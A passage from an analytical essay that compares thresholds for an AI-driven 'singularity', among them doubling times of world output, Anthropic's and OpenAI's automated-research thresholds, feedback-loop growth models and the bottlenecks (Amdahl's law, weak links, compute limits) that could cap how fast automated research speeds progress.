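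The range of "week to a month" doesn't quite follow from the figures Hanson gives. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives three weeks. A range of a week to a month would require a present doubling time of about five years. The difference matters because doublings compound, so an economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, while one that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold.

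Two past jumps are also very little evidence for the size of a third. According to an essay from Foresight Institute, if every jump were about equally large, the growth modes would get shorter and shorter and the formula would reach infinity at a finite date. To avoid this, the essay assumes that each jump is a quarter the size of the last. After speeding up by factors of 250 and 60, growth would then speed up by a factor of 15, and the economy would double about once a year. The essay finds some support in the number of scientific papers, which was already doubling every 15 years from the 1700s, long before the mature industrial economy grew at that pace. Computing has more recently doubled about every year. The essay fairly calls this reasoning a shot in the dark, but Hanson's assumption of equal jumps isn't much better supported. The same history is compatible with a doubling time of three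 weeks or of a year.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used doubling times to define slow and fast takeoff, where takeoff is the period in which AI transforms the economy. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 per cent. Because the test depends on the order of these doublings, people who disagree about how suddenly AI will change the world can use it to say what they expect to see first.

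The test is easier to pass than it may sound. A smooth curve passes if each doubling takes at least a quarter as long as the one before, which means a β of −2 or higher in the growth equation used earlier. The hyperbolic curve described earlier therefore counts as a slow takeoff, even though it reaches infinity in year 40.

### A century of science in a decade

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about tenfold. He expected a large gain because he thought more intelligence would produce many more of the discoveries that move the field forward. He didn't expect a hundredfold gain, because cells and animals take time to grow and clinical trials take time to run. Amodei offered this as a forecast, not as a threshold.

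In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse considered a century of technological progress in a decade, across all fields. They were interested in decisions because new technologies force governments and the public to make choices, and people don't deliberate ten times faster when inventions arrive ten times faster. They asked readers to imagine the events of the last hundred years squeezed into ten. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which took thirteen days, would have been over in about 31 hours.

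If knowledge normally grows by a constant percentage each year, a tenfold speed-up produces more than ten times as much new knowledge per year, and the multiple rises over time. Suppose the stock of knowledge normally grows by 3 per cent a year, and ten years of this growth now happen in each calendar year. In the first year, people would have to deal with about 11 times as much new knowledge as they used to in a year. In the tenth year, they would have to deal with about 160 times as much, because the stock would already have grown 14-fold. If knowledge normally grew by a fixed amount each year, the multiple would stay at ten.

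### The thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, still called it the latest version on November 6. One of its thresholds concerns automated research, and Anthropic will consider it met in either of two situations:

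- Its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of competitive.
- There is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because of the automation of AI research.

For the second, Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to advance at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The comparison with three generations makes it harder for one unusually good model to meet the threshold.

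"Twice the rate" here means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, so its effective computing power grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Anthropic clarified its definition in April 2026 after readers pointed out that the wording could be clearer.

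OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a higher figure, which is one model generation of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. An example would be a step like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in four weeks, at a pace the company could sustain for several months. Either this speedup or an AI research scientist of superhuman ability would show that a model had reached the framework's Critical level for AI self-improvement. At that level a model can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. A model reaches the lower level, High, if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024.

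OpenAI may soon change these levels. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still using the framework on September 1, when it rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. Self-improvement is rated separately.

Under Anthropic's threshold, progress can double while people still do much of the research. OpenAI, however, takes a sustained fivefold speed-up as evidence of full automation, so a laboratory that reached this pace would count as fully automated even if people still chose the experiments. This makes it true by definition that such speed requires full automation, but doesn't give a reason to believe it.

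Critics have also attacked OpenAI's threshold as too late and too hard to measure. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that once a company has sustained a fivefold pace for several months, it is too late to act. If "several" means three, the company would have made 15 months' worth of progress, at the 2024 pace, before reaching the threshold. The post proposes halting development when AI can complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take skilled people two months. This threshold would measure ability instead of speed, with the advantage that an outside body could test for it.

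Both companies wrote these thresholds as warnings for safety policy, and neither calls its threshold a singularity. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and a model rated Critical could open new ones. At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's plans for its threshold include keeping logs of all critical AI development and publishing risk reports for outside experts to review. A useful warning has to come early, so these thresholds should be lower than the rate of progress at which people lose track.

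### The numbers side by side

The table's speed-up factors for output compare each doubling time with 23.4 years, the time output takes to double at 3 per cent annual growth. The other speed-up factors use the baseline that each author chose.

| Threshold or forecast | Doubling time | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's earlier mark, world output | 4 years | 6 |
| Davidson, world output | 2.6 years | 9 |
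| Christiano's later mark, world output | 1 year | 23 |
| Foresight Institute, world output | 1 year | 23 |
| Hanson, recalculated from a 15-year doubling | 3 weeks to 3 months | 90 to 390 |
| Hanson, as he stated it | 1 week to 1 month | 280 to 1,200 |
| Amodei, biology and medicine | | about 10 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, all technology | | 10 |
| Anthropic, AI capabilities | | 2 |
| OpenAI, AI model generations | | 5 |

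The second column has blanks because biology and technology have no unit that could double. Anthropic and OpenAI state their thresholds relative to an earlier pace, not as a doubling time. But Anthropic's example implies one, since effective computing power that grows 9-fold a year doubles every 3.8 months, and at twice that pace it would double every 1.9 months. The latter is within Hanson's recalculated range, but an economy that doubled that quickly would be transformed within a year, whereas effective computing power is only an input to making an AI model.

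### Why one threshold doesn't imply another

The speed-up factor for a year of AI research depends on what is measured. Suppose Anthropic's example company doubles its rate of progress while its computing power still grows only 3-fold a year. To reach an 81-fold overall gain, its algorithms must become 27 times as efficient in a year, which would have taken three years at the old rate (3 × 3 × 3). The speed-up factor is then 2 for capabilities but 3 for algorithms.

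The researchers have to speed up even more. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so that progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of their product. With computing power unchanged, tripling that progress takes nine times as much labour. She puts the required increase in labour at four to nine times, or perhaps ten allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. A company could therefore truthfully report either that AI had made its researchers nine times as productive or that progress had doubled.

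The effect on the world economy could be small by comparison. Suppose better AI currently adds 0.3 percentage points to world growth of 3 per cent, and a doubled pace of AI research doubles this contribution. Growth rises to 3.3 per cent, and the doubling time of the economy falls from 23.4 years to 21.3, a speed-up factor of 1.1. (The 0.3 is an invented figure, and a larger one would give a larger effect.) The contribution could also grow much more once AI can do a wide range of jobs, so a doubled pace of AI research might be an early sign of explosive growth, though it would not be explosive growth itself. Firms could take years to put the new models to use.

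Output can also surge with little new knowledge. Guyana's economy grew by more than 30 per cent a year in 2022, 2023 and 2024, mostly because companies were pumping newly found oil with techniques they already had. The whole world couldn't grow that fast for long by pumping oil, but robots that built more robots and factories to a fixed design might produce similar growth. Such an economy would pass Davidson's threshold while giving people little new to understand, although they would still have to deal with pollution and upheaval in jobs.

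### Which of these rates people could absorb

People could probably absorb a doubled pace of AI research, at least for a few years. Regulators and customers would have two years' worth of new models to deal with each year, which is unpleasant but manageable with more staff. Software security may be an exception. Whether Anthropic has reached this pace is a close call: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated a factor of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

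OpenAI's fivefold pace would be much harder to keep up with. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If a new generation arrived every four weeks, nearly three would appear during such an investigation, so the findings would describe systems the company had already replaced. OpenAI similarly justifies its threshold by saying that new risks could emerge faster than its current oversight practices can identify and reduce them. This is close to the rate definition, except that it concerns one company's ability to oversee its own models. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has since expressed the concern more broadly, warning that AI that improves itself without enough safeguards could advance faster than people can understand or supervise.

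Amodei's tenfold pace in biology looks more manageable, even though the factor is twice as large. His forecast already allows for the time experiments and trials take, so people would have tested many of the results before using them. US regulators approve about fifty new drugs a year, and ten times as many would be about ten a week. No doctor could follow them all, but specialists already divide this work, and regulators could hire more reviewers. Discoveries that don't have to go through trials, such as methods for making a dangerous virus, would be harder to manage.

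Society plausibly could not absorb the tenfold pace of progress across every field that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. When one field speeds up, society can shift people and attention to it from the others, but not when every field speeds up together. Legislatures, courts and schools would have to handle all the changes at once. AI advisers could help, as MacAskill and Moorhouse hope, but people would still need time to decide whether to trust the advice.

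The thresholds for output are harder to judge because they don't specify how much of the growth comes from new knowledge. China's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year for three decades, doubling roughly every seven years, and people there adapted. They could draw largely on techniques that other countries had already tried. People in a world economy that doubled every four years would have nobody to copy, but they might still keep up if most of the growth came from building more of what already exists.

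People as they are now almost certainly couldn't keep up with an economy that doubled every month. A law that took a year to pass would apply to an economy 4,096 times as large as when it was drafted. Growth on that scale could hardly come from copying existing factories alone. But Hanson expected much of the work to be done by emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains that could run far faster than the originals. An emulation running a thousand times as fast as a person would experience about 83 years each month. If emulations count as part of humanity, humanity might keep up with Hanson's economy, although people with biological brains would not.

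## How partly automated research can feed on itself

Most people who forecast rates like these expect them to come from a feedback loop. Machines do part of the research, and the results improve the machines or raise incomes, which pay for more machines. The better or additional machines then do more research. Good described this loop for machines that do all the thinking, but a weaker version also runs when they do only some of it.

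Today, discoveries by human researchers do not lead to more researchers, because they make people richer but richer societies do not have more children. In the past, when most people lived close to hunger, a better crop could feed a larger population, and some of the extra people would find further improvements. Machines restore the link between income and the number of researchers. They also make it faster, since a company can buy more computers within months, while a child takes more than twenty years to become a scientist.

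Each improvement helps find the next one, but the next one is usually harder to find. The feedback loop leads to explosive progress only if the first effect is stronger.

### A loop in one kind of research

Take research on computer chips. Suppose that the number of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed, and that machines do a share f of the research tasks. Let H be the computing power of one chip. In the simplest model, research effort is proportional to H^f, so if machines do a fifth of the tasks, doubling H raises research effort by a factor of 2^0.2, or 15 per cent. Adding this to the earlier growth equation gives

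dH/dt = H^f × H^(1−β) = H^(1−(β−f))

This is the same equation with β − f in place of β, so automation subtracts from diminishing returns. Growth is hyperbolic whenever f exceeds β.

For chips, β is only about 0.2, based on figures from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. The table applies the equation to chips whose power initially doubles every two years.

| Share of chip research that machines do | β − f | Each doubling, against the one before | Formula reaches infinity after |
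|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 7% longer | never |
| 20% | 0 | equally long | never |
| 25% | −0.05 | 3% shorter | 58 years |
| 50% | −0.30 | 19% shorter | 10 years |
| 100% | −0.80 | 43% shorter | 4 years |

Crossing the 20 per cent line makes little difference at first. After ten years, chips have become 24 times as powerful if machines do 15 per cent of the research, and 45 times as powerful if they do 25 per cent. Both would look like ordinary rapid progress, although only the 25 per cent curve goes to infinity.

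### The condition for several loops together

Research in one field also produces better machines for research in other fields. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combined the loops in one model and found that growth becomes hyperbolic if

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that machines do in one kind of work, and each β measures the diminishing returns in one kind of research:

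- Y is the production of goods and services, including chips;
- S is software research, which gets more AI work out of the same chips;
- H is hardware research, which makes better chips;
- A is research on all other technology.

Owners of capital receive a share α of income, and labour receives the remaining 1 − α.

To see where the terms come from, suppose that total machine work rises by 1 per cent. Effort in software research then rises by fS per cent, and software eventually becomes fS/βS per cent better than it would have been. Hardware likewise improves by fH/βH per cent. Output of goods rises by fY per cent because machines make some of the goods, and better general technology raises it further. That last effect is divided by 1 − α because people invest part of the extra output in buildings and equipment, which raises output again. Higher output pays for proportionally more chips.

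The total amount of machine work is the number of chips multiplied by hardware quality and software quality, so the percentage increases in these three factors add up. If a 1 per cent increase in machine work leads to increases that add up to more than 1 per cent, the next round is larger still.

Davidson and colleagues' values are about 1 for βS, 0.2 for βH and 3.1 for βA. With a labour share of about 0.6, the condition becomes

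fY + fS + 5fH + 0.54fA > 1

| Where machines do some of the work | Left-hand side | Share of tasks at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, in equal shares | 7.54f | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 17% |
| Hardware research alone | 5f | 20% |
| Software research alone | f | 100% |

Hardware contributes the most because its β is low. Even fully automating research on all other technology would add only 0.54, which is not enough to produce an explosion by itself.

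If machines did all software research and nothing else, the sum would be exactly at the boundary of 1 and growth would be exponential. A little automation elsewhere would raise the sum above 1. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in the other sectors. The sum is then 1.33, with most of the excess over 1 coming from hardware, and the model reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that the growth formula goes to infinity. Knowledge would exceed people's capacity to process it somewhat earlier.

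### Whether full automation is needed

If this model is roughly right, an explosion does not require full automation. People could still do 87 per cent of the work, including choosing all the goals and checking all the results. Anyone who claims that full automation is necessary would have to show that the tasks left to people limit the overall pace of research, however much work the machines do.

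The basic version of the model assumes that enough extra machine work can make up for missing human work. When machines do 13 per cent of the tasks, though, doubling research effort with the same number of people takes about 200 times as much machine work. In some fields, no amount would be enough. If machines write the software for a drug trial and people run the trial, writing 200 times as much software won't produce twice as many results. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn their conclusion if automation advances fast enough, but that condition is more demanding than automating 13 per cent of tasks and stopping there.

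A share of 13 per cent is also more than it may sound, because this kind of model weights each task by what people spend on it. A laboratory whose machines write nearly all the code could still have a low f if most of its budget goes on experiments. The 13 per cent applies to the whole economy, and in a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

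Full automation isn't sufficient either. Cunningham and colleagues point out, contrary to Good, that diminishing returns could still prevent an explosion. If βS were 1.5, for example, fully automated software research would contribute only 0.67 to the sum, and growth would slow unless other loops made up the difference.

The condition also covers only whether growth eventually explodes, not when. In the chip example, if machines do 21 per cent of the research, growth explodes after almost 290 years, and the assumptions would have failed long before then. A loop that doesn't meet the condition can still have a large effect. If each round of improvement is nine tenths the size of the one before, the rounds add up to ten times the original improvement (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). Such a loop could bring about a singularity under the rate definition.

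### Returns to software research

The software loop gets the most attention because it doesn't require new factories. It is also the most sensitive to the value of β. Software research could explode by itself once machines did 80 per cent of it if βS were 0.8, but if βS were 1.2, it couldn't do so even if machines did all of it.

Researchers usually estimate the return, 1/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined such estimates and judged it plausible that the return is above 1. That would be enough for software progress to accelerate by itself if machines did all the research. The historical figures imply no acceleration if machines do none of it.

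Cunningham and colleagues calculate a return of almost exactly 1. They take the efficiency of AI algorithms to have tripled each year, meaning that developers needed a third of the previous year's computing power to reach the same ability. Research effort, which combines staff and computing power for experiments, also roughly tripled each year.

But researchers disagree about how fast efficiency grows. The next table shows the return implied by other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

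| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | β |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| 2.5-fold (the largest models) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.5 |

The 3.5-fold and 10-fold estimates cover every stage of building a model, while the lower ones cover only the first and largest stage of training. Still, the published estimates vary enough to change the answer to whether software could explode by itself.

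If new algorithms help mainly when developers run them on very large computers, better software achieves little without more hardware. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, ability equals T × min(A, T), where T is the computing power for training and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A exceeds T, improving the algorithms further achieves nothing until somebody builds a bigger computer. Cunningham and colleagues also give a possible reason to discount this problem. Developers have been buying more computing power every year, so they have had good reason to look for algorithms that suit large computers and little reason to look for others.

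Experiments need computing power as well as researchers' labour. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but their results were inconclusive. If labour is a poor replacement, a million automated researchers could be idle most of the time because they lack the computing power to run experiments.

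Machines may also run into diminishing returns sooner than people do. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. So far agents have mostly made the easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit. The β that applies to machines could be higher than the one in the historical record, so an early burst of improvements would be weak evidence of how many will follow.

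To allow for these uncertainties, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, varied the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to later research and the distance to the physical limits of efficient computing. They estimated a 60 per cent chance that, if AI could already do all AI research, a software explosion would pack more than three years of AI progress into one year. In August 2025, participants in a METR study gave a much lower chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, with a median of 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among forecasters with strong track records. Unlike Davidson and Houlden, they had to allow for the possibility that the automation wouldn't arrive in time.

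Even if software falls short, chip production may sustain accelerating progress. Machines that build more chips to an existing design need no new ideas, so diminishing returns to research don't slow them. In the condition above, fully automated production gives an fY of 1, which reaches the boundary without any discoveries. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that this loop by itself could sustain accelerating progress at about 80 per cent, a figure based on judgement rather than measurement. The loop runs only as fast as machines can build factories and power stations.

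### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

The common name for AI improving AI is recursive self-improvement. According to a note from METR (2026), some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no people. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask whether there is a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

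Today's rapid progress doesn't show that AI has passed this strict test. The total computing power of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. AI companies have paid for much of this growth with investors' money rather than revenue, so part of the economic loop currently depends on investors' expectation that AI will become much more valuable.

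To apply the test, Cunningham and colleagues measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks. They follow one turn of the loop:

1. Algorithms become twice as efficient, which raises the index by about 4.5 points.
2. More capable models make researchers more productive, by some percentage for each point.
3. The extra research effort makes algorithms more efficient. With a return of 1, doubling the effort eventually doubles the efficiency.

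The loop sustains itself if a doubling in efficiency leads to at least another doubling. This requires each point on the index to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent (closer to 17 with compounding). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

Nobody has measured this percentage directly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, below the threshold, which would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

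At 9 per cent, each round of feedback produces a little over half as much improvement as the round before. An outside improvement that doubled efficiency would eventually lead to an almost fivefold total gain, and growth from the feedback would then stop.

The true figure over this period was probably lower than 9 per cent, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineers don't speed up research in proportion. But 9 per cent is an average, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the early ones. If productivity doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be too high. If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three times, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which even the 9 per cent average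 would exceed.

So the calculation is weak evidence that the loop was not yet sustaining itself. Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calculation "very loose" in the METR note and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be narrow. Machines improve fastest at tasks whose results they can check easily, such as making a program run faster, and these include much of the work of improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, these abilities are more likely to accelerate sharply than abilities across the economy. Even a narrow acceleration may not last. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, using the chip better can at most double the program's speed. A narrow explosion could still produce a great many results in mathematics and software while the rest of the economy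 grew at its usual pace.

### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) examines the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that it rests on growth assumptions for which its defenders have given too little support. He questions whether the improvement would keep accelerating for long enough more than whether machines can improve themselves.

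The philosopher David Chalmers, one of the defenders Thorstad answers, assumed that more intelligent designers are proportionally better at designing intelligent systems. On that assumption, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers could design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on without end. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, every machine still improves on the one before, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Thorstad thinks there are good reasons to expect gains to shrink. Ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up the rest, physical limits apply, and large increases in computing power have often brought only modest increases in ability.

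This objection works well against anyone who infers an explosion from self-improvement alone, but less well against Davidson and colleagues, who don't assume that gains stay proportional. Their β values measure how quickly ideas have become harder to find, and the condition is met if automation can outweigh that effect. The historical figures for chips suggest that fairly modest automation could.

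Thorstad's doubts about duration are harder to answer. The β values come from past decades, and an explosion would carry technology far beyond the range in which they were measured. If β rises as chips or algorithms approach physical limits, a loop that satisfies the condition today could stop doing so after a few doublings. The METR note lists several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, but finds the evidence for none of them overwhelming. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks an explosion is impossible, but it doesn't meet the burden of proof that Thorstad places on those who expect one.

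The singularity hypothesis that Thorstad disputes also requires more than the rate definition does. Automated research could produce the century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, and then run out of easy improvements. The machines might never become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, so Thorstad could be right about the hypothesis even if discoveries had plausibly come faster than people could absorb them.

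## How the tasks left to people limit the speed

The feedback from automated research leads to an explosion only if extra machine work can make up for the work that people still have to do. If it cannot, the tasks left to people limit the overall pace of research, however fast the machines become. This is the best argument that a singularity requires full automation.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project takes people 100 days and machines can take over 90 days' worth of the work. If the machines are ten times as fast as people, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, a speed-up of about 5. If they are a thousand times as fast, it takes just over 10 days. Even if the machines finish instantly, people still need 10 days for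 their part.

In general, if a share h of the work stays at human speed and machines do the rest m times as fast, the speed-up factor is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/m)

The overall speedup never exceeds 1/h, however large m becomes. If 10 per cent of the work is left to people, the limit is 10 times the old pace, and if 1 per cent is left, it is 100 times. The share h is measured by how long tasks took at the old pace, not by how many there are, so a single slow task out of a thousand can account for most of h.

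Progress can therefore run at N times the old pace only if people keep no more than 1/N of the work. The table applies this limit to some of the thresholds and forecasts described earlier, on the generous assumption that machines work instantly. For the thresholds about world output, it crudely treats the whole economy as one large job.

| Threshold or forecast | Speed-up factor | Least that machines must do | Most that people can keep, out of every 40 hours |
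|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI capabilities | 2 | 50% | 20 hours |
| OpenAI, AI model generations | 5 | 80% | 8 hours |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, all technology | 10 | 90% | 4 hours |
| Christiano's later mark, world output | 23 | 96% | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Hanson, as he stated it | 280 to 1,200 | 99.6% to 99.9% | 2 to 9 minutes |

Unlimited speed therefore requires full automation, but a finite threshold does not. The forum commenter who put the slope at 1/epsilon was nearly right. If speed is measured in multiples of the old pace, that slope would let people keep a share epsilon of the work, which is tiny but not zero. At the lower thresholds, they could keep a meaningful role. Four hours in every forty might be enough to choose a project's goals and read its main results, but two minutes would not.

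The higher thresholds are harder to reach if machines work at a finite speed. Machines that worked a hundred times as fast as people would have to do 91 per cent of the work for a tenfold speed-up, and they could not reach Hanson's range even if they did all the work.

### Weak links

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed a similar problem, in which sectors whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors that improve slowly take up more of it. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

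One of their examples shows how strong this Baumol effect can be. Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so the share left to people shrinks towards zero, yet labour still earns about two thirds of all income. The automated goods become so cheap that people spend little on them and most of their money on the few tasks that still require a person.

How much the tasks left to people limit growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, more of one task cannot make up for less of another at all, just as extra wheels cannot make up for a missing engine. Between 0 and 1, it can do so only up to a point. At 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for almost any shortage of another. Aghion and colleagues find that if σ is below 1, growth does not explode until machines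 do every task, whereas if σ is exactly 1, it can explode once they do a large enough share. The earlier calculation, in which 13 per cent automation was enough for an explosion, used a σ of 1.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the essential tasks weak links. They ask what would happen to output if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a share s of costs. Their answer is that output would be multiplied by

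(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of the economy. If σ is 0.5, infinitely good machines for everything software now does would raise output by about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti also consider half of all paid work, roughly a third of the economy, as a stand-in for all jobs that could be done remotely on a computer. Infinite productivity in those jobs would raise output by 50 per cent if σ is 0.5, and by slightly less than 20 per cent at their preferred value of 0.3.

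When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula gives the same limit as Amdahl's law. When σ is 0.3, the limit is much lower. If people kept 5 per cent of the work, the maximum gain would be 3.6-fold, compared with 20-fold under Amdahl's law.

However, the formula assumes that people whose work disappears do not move to the remaining tasks. Suppose instead that people did all the work beforehand, and that everyone whose work disappeared moved and did the new work as well as those already there. The remaining tasks would then have 20 times as many people, and the gain would be about 72-fold. Research probably falls between these two cases. A programmer cannot quickly take over a surgeon's part in a clinical trial, but might learn to judge which experiments are worth running.

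The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives this sort of judgement as an example of a weak link in research. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

### Research that runs short of computing power

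AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and this can hold up progress even if machines do all the thinking. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the problem with a formula that economists often use for production:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of AI progress, K is computing power and L is research labour, whether by people or machines. All three equal 1 today. The weight α measures how much computing power matters, and Forethought sets it at one half. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

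If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the pace approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 32. AI researchers using today's chips could then make progress at most about 30 times as fast, however many there were and however clever they were. The pace would also approach the ceiling slowly. A thousand times as much research labour would give a speed-up of about 10, and a million times as much would give 24.

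| ρ | σ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| −2.33 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | no limit |

The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. According to Forethought, economists' estimates of ρ for other kinds of production range from about −1.2 to −0.15, and one estimate for US manufacturing is −0.4. If ρ were also −0.4 for AI research, it could never reach the tenfold pace without more chips.

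Forethought doubts that computing power for experiments would limit the speed of AI progress. Economists have mostly measured what happens when the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, and an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. Their data also cover extra workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a laboratory's researchers were as good as its best one. And if an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability on the same chips.

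A sceptic can reply that only experiments nearly as large as the biggest models matter, and that better algorithms do not let researchers run more of them. Forethought answers that algorithms have kept improving over the past ten years even though the largest models have grown faster than the supply of chips, which has reduced the number of such experiments the world can run. This is a good answer, though smaller experiments may not remain a reliable guide.

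Forethought also argues that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, because abundant researchers could greatly improve the choice and design of experiments. This is more a restatement of the disagreement than evidence. Forethought's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which means computing power would matter little at first but much more later. It puts the chance of a very large software explosion, a 100,000-fold rise in effective computing power within a year on existing hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent.

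Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly from 27 observations, each covering one AI laboratory in one year, but their estimates were inconclusive. From 2014 to 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and laboratories bought far more of it for each employee. Laboratories would do this if computers could easily replace researchers, and it gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

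The answer changes if one counts frontier experiments, which are test runs as large as a laboratory's biggest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that researchers were of little use without the experiments. On this measure, the estimated elasticity σ is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers alone would achieve nothing.

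Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every laboratory used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier experiments stayed constant, but the second estimate is about how laboratories chose that number. The first estimate falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently, and the ceiling applies again at any value below 1.

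### Work that has to happen in order

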